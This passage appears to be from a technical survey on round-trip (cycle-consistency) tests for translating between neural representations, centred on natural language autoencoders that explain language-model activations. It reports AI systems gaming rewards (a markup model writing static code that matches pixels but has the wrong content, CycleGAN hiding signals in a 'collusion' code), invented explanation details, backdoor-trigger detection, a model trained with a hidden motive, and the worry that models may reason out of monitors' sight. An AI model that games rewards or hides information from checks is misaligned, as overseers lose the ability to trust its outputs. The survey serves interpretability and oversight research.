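*TraVeLGAN* (Amodio and Krishnaswamy, 2019) drops the cycle-consistency loss and instead requires the difference between two originals to match the difference between their translations, as measured by a third network. The paper illustrates why this can help by translating abacuses into crosswords. Cycle training turned every black bead into a white square and every gap into a black one, which is easy to reverse but doesn't look like a crossword. When the two collections were similar, such as sketches and photographs of shoes, ordinary cycle training still had lower pixel error in both directions. The third network and F also train together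 to reduce the same loss, so they could in principle develop a private code.

### Hidden signals in 2025 and 2026

Cycle training remains common, as does the difficulty of translating between domains with different amounts of detail. *CycleDiff* (2025) uses diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, but still trains its translators with adversarial, cycle-consistency and identity losses. *CSHNet* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes translation from a less detailed domain to a more detailed one, such as from sketches to detailed images, as a significant challenge. *Digital Staining with Knowledge Distillation* (2025) notes that translators trained with only cycle-consistency and adversarial losses can add or remove structures in medical images, and includes a loss that transfers knowledge from another network.

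*UniCycleFlow* (2026) replaces the two translators with one model that gradually moves images from one collection to the other. This doesn't by itself prevent hidden signals, because if the return trip runs the same process backwards, the round trip succeeds by design, so the translated image must still contain every detail of the original.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects surprising behaviour by AI systems, including CycleGAN's hidden signals, which it describes as collusion. Some recent systems avoid this collusion by freezing the return map. *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) scores captions by giving them to a fixed image generator and comparing the result with the original picture. *CycleCap* (2026) uses a similar score to train a captioning model, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.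 The frozen generator can't learn a code, but the captioning model can still learn to exploit the generator's quirks.

Even a frozen return map with no quirks isn't enough if the error measure is too crude. In *AesCode* (2026), researchers trained a model that writes markup, the code that describes how a page looks, to make the rendered page match a reference image. Its score for charts fell from 42 to between 10 and 15. Before this training, the model had drawn proper charts for 73 prompts. Afterwards it did so for between 8 and 26, depending on the training method, and otherwise wrote static markup that closely matched the reference image's pixels but had the wrong content. The model could do this without a hidden signal because the reward measured only how the page looked.

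Hidden signals can also come from an attacker. *DEFUSE* (2026) looks for images that trigger a planted fault in a network. It reconstructs each image from the network's representation and treats a poor match as suspicious. When researchers slightly altered the images in one test to make the reconstructions match better, the detector's AUC was 0.78. Adding random noise to the altered images raised the AUC to 0.90.

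## Round trips from activations to text and back

A translation is easier to inspect in English sentences than in numbers. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for translating a language model's activations (the representations inside it) into English and back. They call the pair of translators a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. The outward map F, the verbalizer, is a language model that receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it, called an explanation. The return map G, the reconstructor, is another language model that computes an activation from the explanation alone.

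Nobody has the correct English description of an activation, so nobody can measure the one-way error. Training instead relies on the round trip that starts from the activation. As the bird example showed, that round trip exposes distinctions that are missing from the text but can fail to detect ones that the text adds.

### How the two models learn

Both translators start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers put the activation h, multiplied by a constant, in its place. The verbalizer then samples an explanation z. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its last activation into the estimate G(z). With h scaled to length 1, the loss is

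L = E_h E_z ‖h − G(z)‖²,

where the inner average is over the explanations that F might write for h.

Plain copies trained badly because the verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation as input and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one. The prompt asked for the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next word. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

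From then on, each training step samples explanations for a batch of activations and updates both models.

- The reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step, with the sampled explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets.
- The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because the error cannot pass back through a choice of words. Each explanation earns the reward r(h, z) = −‖h − G(z)‖². In the version for open models, training compares several explanations of the same activation and makes the better ones more likely.

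A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-started version, F₀. In effect, the verbalizer maximises

E[r(h, z)] − β KL(F(·|h) ‖ F₀(·|h)),

where the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of different texts have moved from F₀'s, and β is the weight of the penalty. Nothing else in the objective favours readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations turned into garbled text while the FVE went on rising.

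FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps and ended between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

### Whether the explanations became more informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests with known answers on NLAs for three Claude models. Scores generally rose with the FVE, but some gains were small. The NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. That NLA had the lowest FVE of the three and the best results on four of the five tests, so the FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. A language model that read the original text would probably have done well too, so the tests show that the explanations contain information about the input, but not that they reveal anything the text doesn't.

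The researchers also looked for a private code between the two models by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly, and the gap didn't widen during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But these changes preserve the meaning of the explanations, including any false claims, so the tests would miss a code made of such claims.

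In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such codes in small artificial settings where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored that wording but still responded to the true claims.

### Editing an explanation as a causal test

If an activation contains a plan, changing the plan should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the line break, before Opus had written anything, the explanation referred repeatedly to a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference:

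Δ = G(z_edited) − G(z).

They then added this direction to the original activation at the line break,

h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the size of the push relative to the activation. Once α reached 0.5, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd or incoherent.

Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus's rhyme. Adding Δ may work better because subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels errors that G makes in both. The added vector can also be much larger than the difference between the two reconstructions, since at α = 0.5 it is half as long as the activation.

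The experiment provides better evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer. It shows that G turns "mouse instead of rabbit" into a direction that affects Opus's rhymes. A researcher could have typed both descriptions by hand, so the edit could work even if the verbalizer's explanation was a guess. A useful control would be to add the same Δ at a position where the explanations mention no rhyme.

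A second experiment largely answers the objection that a vector made from text about mice simply makes the word "mouse" more likely. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations and added the average difference to the activation at one token of the prompt. Odd answers became more common than after adding a random vector, even though the edit only reversed what the explanations said about rewards. Opus's tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

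### The right theme with invented details

Explanations usually match the theme of a passage but often contain invented details, which researchers call confabulations. For a text about a historical dynasty, an explanation might include a king who isn't in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example of an explanation that included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the input.

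Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the explanations of Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and check each against the source text. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that the text supported 64% of the claims about its theme, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details. The false claims were usually still related to the text's subject.

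The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared in the explanations of earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. In practice, they read explanations for themes and give a specific claim more weight if it recurs. This is sensible, but neighbouring activations have a lot in common, so a wrong guess could also recur.

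These checks compare an explanation with the text, not with the activation. The verbalizer may correctly guess a detail that the activation doesn't contain. And if an explanation describes what the model suspects or intends, there is no text to check it against.

### Why reconstruction tolerates false claims

The invented king is the same kind of error as the sparrow in the bird example. Suppose an activation represents "a king of Korea's Joseon dynasty" without representing which one. The verbalizer writes "Jungjong", and the reconstructor learns to treat any such name as "some Joseon king". The round trip succeeds, so the false detail doesn't lower the score. The name might score better than the accurate phrase, because explanations have a length limit and one word conveys the country, the period and the subject.

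*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. In the source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of a man whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but the explanation does show that the passage is about someone's real name, and the surnames share some letters with Grizzell.

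Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much false claims matter by deleting claims one at a time and measuring the rise in reconstruction error. Deleting true claims raised the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge a single claim. Dingeto instead replaced individual claims with false alternatives, using an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing a claim noticeably changed the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the claim test is equally insensitive, the true figure is nearer 7% or 8%. Linear probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general subject, which suggests that many of the specifics were never in the activations.

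*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* seems to show the opposite of Dingeto's result. This July 2026 post describes an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B whose explanations contained many specific claims, about 90% of which had no support in the text. Swapping all the names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the themes and style lowered it by only 0.072. The two results are probably compatible, because Dingeto changed one claim at a time, and the rest of the explanation can make up for a single change. Swapping every name at once also changes the theme that the names convey, as when Bing Maps becomes a payment service and Redmond becomes Austin.

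The reward can also ignore true information. Lek and colleagues show this by writing μ(z) for the average of all the activations that could have produced explanation z. Since h and the reconstructor's guess u both have length 1, the expected squared error is 2 − 2u · μ(z). The best guess points along μ(z), which gives

lowest expected error = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖.

Suppose the activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that correctly narrows this to "left or right" halves the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The lowest expected error is 2 with or without this explanation, so the verbalizer gains nothing by including the information.

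### Cycle-consistent activation oracles

Chalnev had independently published a very similar method, *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, in March 2026. It builds on activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations (Anthropic, *Activation Oracles*). Chalnev first trained a verbalizer for Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 examples of answering such questions and predicting nearby words. Chalnev then used reinforcement learning for 4,000 steps, rewarding high cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations and applying a KL penalty to keep the text coherent.

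The reconstructed activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the originals, and 95.7% were closest to the correct original among 1,000 candidates. Chalnev cautions that these results mostly confirm that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good. Like Anthropic's, the descriptions got details wrong. When the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles.

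Chalnev also measured what the descriptions left out. A language model answered yes-or-no questions about the original text from the description alone, and a linear probe answered the same questions from the activation.

| Question | Probe on the activation | Reader of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
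| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probe scored higher every time. The low score for language was partly due to training only on English, and adding other languages raised it to 78.5%. Arithmetic was an even clearer example of a lost distinction. For problems with two-digit answers, a probe read the first digit correctly every time, but only 52% of the descriptions included that digit and none gave the exact answer.

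A correct answer in a description would also be hard to interpret, because a verbalizer that can infer the text "4 × 7 =" from the activation can do the multiplication itself. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports a related problem with question-answering oracles, which achieved many of their apparent successes by paraphrasing text near the activation.

A round trip that starts from text might expose invented details, since it would have to preserve everything in the description. Chalnev considered training on such trips but had no suitable texts, because no natural collection of activation descriptions exists and using the verbalizer's own would be circular.

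Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev's retrieval result as the earliest evidence of this.

### Later replications

Zhang and Turner tested how much the result depends on the warm start. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another from summaries they had asked Claude to make false. A language model then judged the claims in each NLA's explanations of 1,000 new texts.

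| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with nearly the same FVE, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less truthful, but it did remove text that didn't help reconstruction. When the researchers ended every summary with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps.

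The false summaries still carried some information, because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. That may explain much of the result, since an NLA trained on only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment also used only one fairly small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61.

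Studies disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat for the Claude models. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that false claims and writing faults increased as the FVE rose. But the explanations also became more useful to a reader for telling apart closely related texts, such as one in which Alice lends Bob a book and one in which Bob lends it to Alice.

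Lek and colleagues also propose a method with a different reward. Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. In the example with four directions, a noisy activation might lie between "up" and "right", and an explanation that said "left or right" would be enough to identify it as "right". The table shows the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

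| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

On average, Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful as those of the retrained NLAs, but most of their claims were still unsupported. One language model did all the judging, so the absolute rates may depend on its strictness.

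The July 2026 post tried a more direct remedy, adding a reward for the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also appear in the source text. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42% on new texts, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. The false details were therefore not necessary for that level of reconstruction. But training rewarded the same string match that was used to measure success, so the measure may overstate the improvement. Lek and colleagues also point out that supervision from the source text can push explanations away from what the activation itself contains.

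The reconstructor doesn't work well as a judge of other people's descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave it existing labels for individual features of a model and compared its output with each feature's own vector. The scores were almost always very bad, though they suspect a flaw in the method, since a feature's vector differs from an ordinary activation.

### How far to rely on the explanations

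NLAs have been most convincing when they suggest hypotheses that researchers can check in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the answer began. Researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language.

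Anthropic also tested NLAs on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. An automated investigator with an NLA but without the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for investigators with other tools. The verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than the activation.

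Checking an explanation is harder when it claims that the model has an unspoken belief, such as a suspicion that a conversation is a safety test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make this suspicion stronger or weaker, for example by making test prompts more realistic. The frequency with which explanations mentioned testing changed broadly as expected. The researchers treat this frequency as useful for comparing conditions, but not as an estimate of how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

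*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) sets out the position of Anthropic's interpretability team. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers may catch less misbehaviour by reading what a model writes. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly.

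## Adding other checks and reaching a verdict

A round trip does not compare F's output with the vector that B computes for the same input. Checks that reveal more about F's output need something extra, such as matched pairs, access to B's later layers, or a concept that both networks can express. No single check detects every fault, so the tester should first check for the one that would do the most harm.

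| What a round trip from A can miss | Check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| F sends inputs to the wrong counterparts | Compare F(x) with B's own vectors on matched pairs | Running both networks on the same inputs, including rare ones |
| B cannot use F's output | Put F(x) into B and let B continue | Access to B's internal layers |
| F changes the meaning of a concept | Change the concept in A and compare the effect in B | A known direction for the concept, plus control directions |
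| F rearranges states that are equally common | Compare the two networks' predictions of what happens next | A predictive model in each network |
| F invents distinctions | Run the round trip from B | A collection of B's vectors |
| F hides a private code in its output | Add noise to F(x) before applying G | Very little |

### How many matched pairs

A handful of matched pairs can rule out a completely wrong correspondence. If F's output is unrelated to the right answer, it will match the right vector among 1,000 candidates about once in 1,000 tries, so three successes out of three would happen by chance about once in a billion. But if F swaps wolves with foxes and translates everything else correctly, only pairs that contain a wolf or a fox expose the mistake.

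Random sampling finds too few such pairs. If a concept appears in 1% of inputs, 20 random pairs have an 82% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of including it at least five times takes about 900 pairs. Choosing five pairs for each of 40 important concepts takes only 200 pairs. Five pairs have a 97% chance of exposing a fault that affects half of a concept's inputs, but only a 41% chance if the fault affects one in ten.

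Small audits are better at rejecting translators than at approving them. If F succeeds on 18 of 20 pairs, its true success rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The audit also needs pairs that were not used to train or select the translator. Suppose a developer trains ten translators, each with a true success rate of 80%, and keeps the one that does best on 20 pairs. That translator will score about 93% on those pairs on average. The developer will also need new pairs after adding the audit pairs to the training data. Adding them can still be worthwhile, since 64 matched clips were enough to fix most of the correspondence in *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?*.

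### Letting B continue from the translation

A translated vector can be close to the right one and still be useless to B, because B's later layers may be sensitive to the remaining error. The tester can check for this by replacing B's own vector with F(x) and comparing the resulting output with B's normal output for the same input.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found that good retrieval did not guarantee success on this kind of test. For three pairs of language models, a small network translated one model's vectors into the other's space. It picked out the right vector among 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted translated vectors into the second model while it generated text, and checked whether the text matched the original question. With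 Phi-3-mini as the second model, it matched in 23% of 30 trials, compared with none when the vector came from a different question. It never matched in the two pairs with Mistral-7B as the second model. The samples are small, and a test with Mistral's own vectors would help show whether the method can detect a good translation in that model at all.

Stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a fitted map. Many researchers train the map to make the combined network give correct answers, but this can succeed without any translation. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) started with a network that recognises handwritten digits and another that had learned only to classify plain patches of colour. They trained a stitch on the colour patches, with each colour assigned to one digit class. The combined network reached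 100% accuracy, although its input contained no digits. The digit network's own accuracy on digits was 99%. Clusters of random noise also worked in place of a real network's vectors, because the stitch only had to learn which cluster belonged with which label.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) finds that stitches trained in this way give the second network vectors very different from those it normally computes. Such stitches can make a different layer look more similar to a given layer than that layer looks to itself. The paper favours fitting the map to the second network's own vectors. A tester should therefore fit F to B's vectors first, freeze it, and use B's later layers only for the test.

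*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) proposes a stricter test that also looks for distinctions that B makes but A doesn't. For each image x, the test starts from random noise and adjusts it into a second image, x′, that A represents almost identically, so F gives almost the same output for both. If B's vectors for x and x′ differ, F's output can't match both, just as one translation of "bird" can't be correct for both a sparrow and a gull in a language that has only separate words for them.

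They fitted stitches using the x′ images and B's responses to them, then tested the stitches on ordinary images. In one test, A had learned to classify pictures from a single coloured pixel that revealed the answer, while B had learned from normal pictures. Under ordinary stitching, the two networks' deep layers appeared highly similar, but under the stricter test the similarity quickly fell to chance. The method needs a separate search for every image, and they tried it only on image classifiers. Because the search starts from noise, x′ may also look unlike anything B would receive in use, and a disagreement about such an image may not matter.

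Stitching often works in only one direction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that A can be stitched perfectly into B for a given task exactly when A's vectors contain all the information about the task that B's vectors contain. The proof assumes that B's later layers make the best possible use of its vectors and that the stitch can be arbitrarily complex. For example, a network already maps each layer to the next, but no return map can restore information that the next layer discards.

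Almudévar and Ortega also compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. Translation worked about equally well in both directions for many pairs, but much better in one direction for others. They therefore score each pair by its worse direction, though someone who needs only F can ignore a failure of G. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in language models. Circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task, were often easier to transfer from a larger model to a smaller one than the other way round.

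The similarity score also depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega almost always found higher similarity when they scored the same layers on sorting images into 20 broad categories instead of 100 narrow ones. A test through B's later layers should therefore use the finest distinction the user cares about.

### Changing one concept

Another way to test meaning is to change one concept in A, translate the change, and see whether it has the same effect in B. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* developed an early version of this test in 2021 to compare a neural network with a simple causal model of the same task. The test swaps part of the internal state between two inputs in both models, and succeeds if the models' outputs agree.

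For two networks, the tester needs a direction d in A that represents a change, such as from "dog" to "elephant". The tester adds the translated direction, M_F d, to B's representation and looks at B's output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* describes such a test. For each word, the researchers computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a rotation on 1,446 words to map these directions from language models into the image representations of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures.

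The researchers then placed two dog photographs side by side in one picture and added the translated change from "dog" to "elephant" to one half. Neither word had been used to fit the rotation. Qwen3-VL reported an elephant in that half and still reported a dog in the other. Across four language models and 24 pairs of words, such edits worked 92% of the time, compared with 100% for Qwen3-VL's own directions and 0% for a rotation fitted to shuffled words. An arbitrary rotation can pass every round trip, but it has almost no chance of passing this test, which requires the translated change to mean the same thing in both models.

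The side effects are also informative. Pushing a language model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely and affect "carburetor" much less. For pairs of language models from different families, the study measured how each push changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words. At the middle layers, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.78 with the changes produced by the receiving model's own direction. With shuffled words, there was no positive correlation.

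A translated concept can also be roughly right without being precise. In the study, directions translated between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiver's own directions. In the classifiers, about two thirds of the increase was shared with closely related classes. The tester should therefore measure the effect on neighbouring concepts as well as on the intended one.

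Control directions are essential because a large enough push in any direction changes the output. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares each direction with three others of the same length: a random one, one at right angles to it, and one from the wrong layer or source. A direction passes only if its effect is more than twice that of each control. Sadeghi and Becker instead adjust the strength of each push so that all the pushes change the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

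With that adjustment, steering directions translated between language models kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own directions. Translated probes usually kept a larger share of their performance, so a translation may be good enough for detecting a concept but not for steering with it. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral text. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on that text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about the concepts, which is another reason to choose test pairs that contain the concept of interest.

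A low similarity between vectors doesn't rule out a useful translation. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that emotion directions kept their effect after translation even when they were only modestly similar to the target model's own directions.

### Matching predictions

If both networks also predict what happens next, the tester can compare their predictions without matched pairs. Let T_A advance A's representation by one time step and T_B do the same for B. Advancing and then translating should give the same result as translating and then advancing:

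F(T_A(x)) = T_B(F(x)).

Suppose a factory divides each day into morning, afternoon and night shifts of eight hours each. The shifts are equally common and always follow the same order, so the states form a ring. A and B both represent the current shift, and A's goal is to service a machine at night. A's three states can be matched one-to-one with B's in six ways, all of which preserve the distribution and pass both round trips.

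| F translates morning, afternoon, night as | Predictions match? | B's state that receives the "night" goal |
|---|---|---|
| morning, afternoon, night | Yes | night |
| afternoon, night, morning | Yes | morning |
| night, morning, afternoon | Yes | afternoon |
| morning, night, afternoon | No | afternoon |
| afternoon, morning, night | No | night |
| night, afternoon, morning | No | morning |

In the fourth row, the map fails because the order of advancing and translating changes the result. Advancing A from morning gives afternoon, which F translates as "night". Translating morning first gives "morning", which B advances to "afternoon".

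The maps in the second and third rows pass because they move every state the same number of places around the ring. Predicting further ahead doesn't reveal the error, since the offset never changes. Both maps would have B service the machine during the wrong shift. The map in the fifth row fails the test but puts the goal in the right place, because it confuses only morning and afternoon.

An observation can rule out all but one of the three remaining maps. If both networks also predict whether it is dark outside, and it is dark only at night, the second and third maps fail too. A single matched pair would also be enough once the predictions match, because each of the three maps sends any given shift to a different place.

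De Blanc combines predictions with observations in the 2011 proposal for translating an agent's goal into a new model of the world. Let A be the old model, B the new one, and F and G matrices of probabilities that translate states between them. For each action a, the matrices T_Aᵃ and T_Bᵃ give the probabilities of the next state, and S_A and S_B give the probabilities of each sensor reading. De Blanc looks for the F and G that minimise

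Σ_a [D(T_Bᵃ ‖ F T_Aᵃ G) + D(T_Aᵃ ‖ G T_Bᵃ F)] + D(S_B ‖ S_A G) + D(S_A ‖ S_B F),

where D adds up the KL divergences between matching columns. (The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's description, because the matrices in the printed formula have incompatible sizes.)

The first term tests whether the old model can replace the new one by translating a state from B into A, advancing it there, and translating the result back. The second does the reverse, and the last two compare sensor readings. If an action changed nothing, its terms would be zero only if both round trips returned every state exactly, so a round-trip check is a special case of this test.

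In the corridor example, the agent can move left or right and can tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Both models use the same names for actions and sensor readings, so a mirrored map would score badly. De Blanc's search settled on several different solutions, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs. Choosing the best run required no matched pairs, which is an advantage over vec2vec, where it is difficult to tell good runs from bad ones without such pairs.

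The chosen map preserves the goal of standing at the right-hand end, but it splits the middle of the five new positions almost equally between the second and third old positions. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second old position, the map would have given the new middle position a value of about 0.5, even though nobody chose that value.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it isn't practical for large models. With neural networks, a tester can instead measure the average distance between F(T_A(x)) and T_B(F(x)) on a sample of vectors. A mismatch can occur even when F is correct, because the two networks may make different predictions. People often replace a model because the new one predicts better. The fairest test uses steps that both networks are known to predict correctly.

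### A complete case

In this invented example, an appliance company has 2 million old customer messages stored only as vectors from network A, because it deleted the texts for privacy. The company now uses network B and wants to translate the archive so that it can search the messages and find reports of smoke, burning or electric shocks with a hazard classifier built for B. Before testing, it decides that search must rank the right message first at least 90% of the time, and that the classifier must find at least 90% of hazard reports.

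The company still has the texts of 200,000 recent messages, so its engineers can run both networks on them. They fit two pairs of translators on 16,000 messages and test them on 4,000 others. One pair is two linear maps fitted separately by ridge regression, and the other is two neural networks trained together with a cycle-consistency loss. For the noise test, the engineers choose a noise level that B's search and hazard classifier tolerate.

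| | Separate linear maps | Jointly trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip FVE | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Round-trip FVE with noise | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| One-way FVE | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Top-1 retrieval among 4,000 messages | 97% | 93% |

The jointly trained networks do better on the round trip but translate worse, and their sharp drop in performance when noise is added suggests that they use a private code. So the engineers keep the linear maps.

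Next they run round trips on 10,000 vectors from the archive. The average normalised error is 0.050, close to the 0.040 for recent messages. But each vector also has a product code, and grouping by product shows that messages about gas heaters have an error of 0.29, compared with 0.043 for everything else. The company stopped selling gas heaters years ago, and messages about them make up 3% of the archive. No recent messages mention them, so the engineers had no examples for training and cannot measure the one-way error. They leave these 60,000 messages out.

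To check the rest of the archive, they find the texts of 120 old messages in files on warranty disputes. F ranks the right vector first for 116 of them, which is consistent with a true rate of 92% to 99%. Messages from disputes aren't a random sample of the archive, but they are the only direct evidence about old messages, and the result agrees with those for recent ones. The company accepts the translation for search.

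Hazard reports make up 0.2% of messages, so the 4,000 test messages contain about eight. Staff therefore search the remaining 180,000 recent texts and collect 300 reports. Their average round-trip error is 0.04, the same as for other messages, and top-1 retrieval is 96%. But B's hazard classifier detects 282 of the 300 (94%) when given B's own vectors and only 186 (62%) when given the translated ones.

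To find out where the distinction disappeared, the engineers train new classifiers on half of the reports and an equal number of ordinary complaints, then test them on the other half. At the same rate of false alarms, the new classifiers find

- 138 of 150 reports from B's own vectors,
- 96 from the translated vectors, and
- 99 from A's original vectors.

A therefore barely separates "the plug gets warm" from "the plug is smoking", and a better F could not recover much of the difference. The round trip from A looked fine because A encoded little of this distinction to begin with. A round trip from B reveals the problem, since B's classifier finds only 61% of the reports afterwards.

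The archive probably contains about 4,000 hazard reports, and the classifier would miss roughly 1,500 of them. The company rejects the translation for this use.

### Combining the results

The tester should judge each group of inputs and each use separately. In the appliance case, ordinary messages belong in the first row of the table below, hazard reports in the second, and gas heaters in the last. "Good" means the translation meets the requirement for the intended use; a low average error alone is not enough.

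| Round-trip error from A | One-way result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | F works on the inputs tested | Accept it for this use, and test rare groups before extending it |
| Low | Bad | Wrong correspondence, a private code, or a distinction that A does not make | Run the noise test and the round trip from B, then probe A for the missing distinction |
| Low | Unmeasured | Could be a good translation or any of the faults in the row above | Obtain matched pairs for the important concepts, or test interventions or predictions |
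| High | Good | G is faulty, or B lacks details that this use does not need | Use F alone, and refit G if the return trip matters |
| High | Bad | F loses information or had too few examples, or B does not represent the distinction | Probe B's own vectors, and refit F with more pairs if the distinction is there |
| High | Unmeasured | Unfamiliar inputs, a faulty G, or a lost distinction | Withhold the translation for these inputs, and run merged examples through B if their originals are available |
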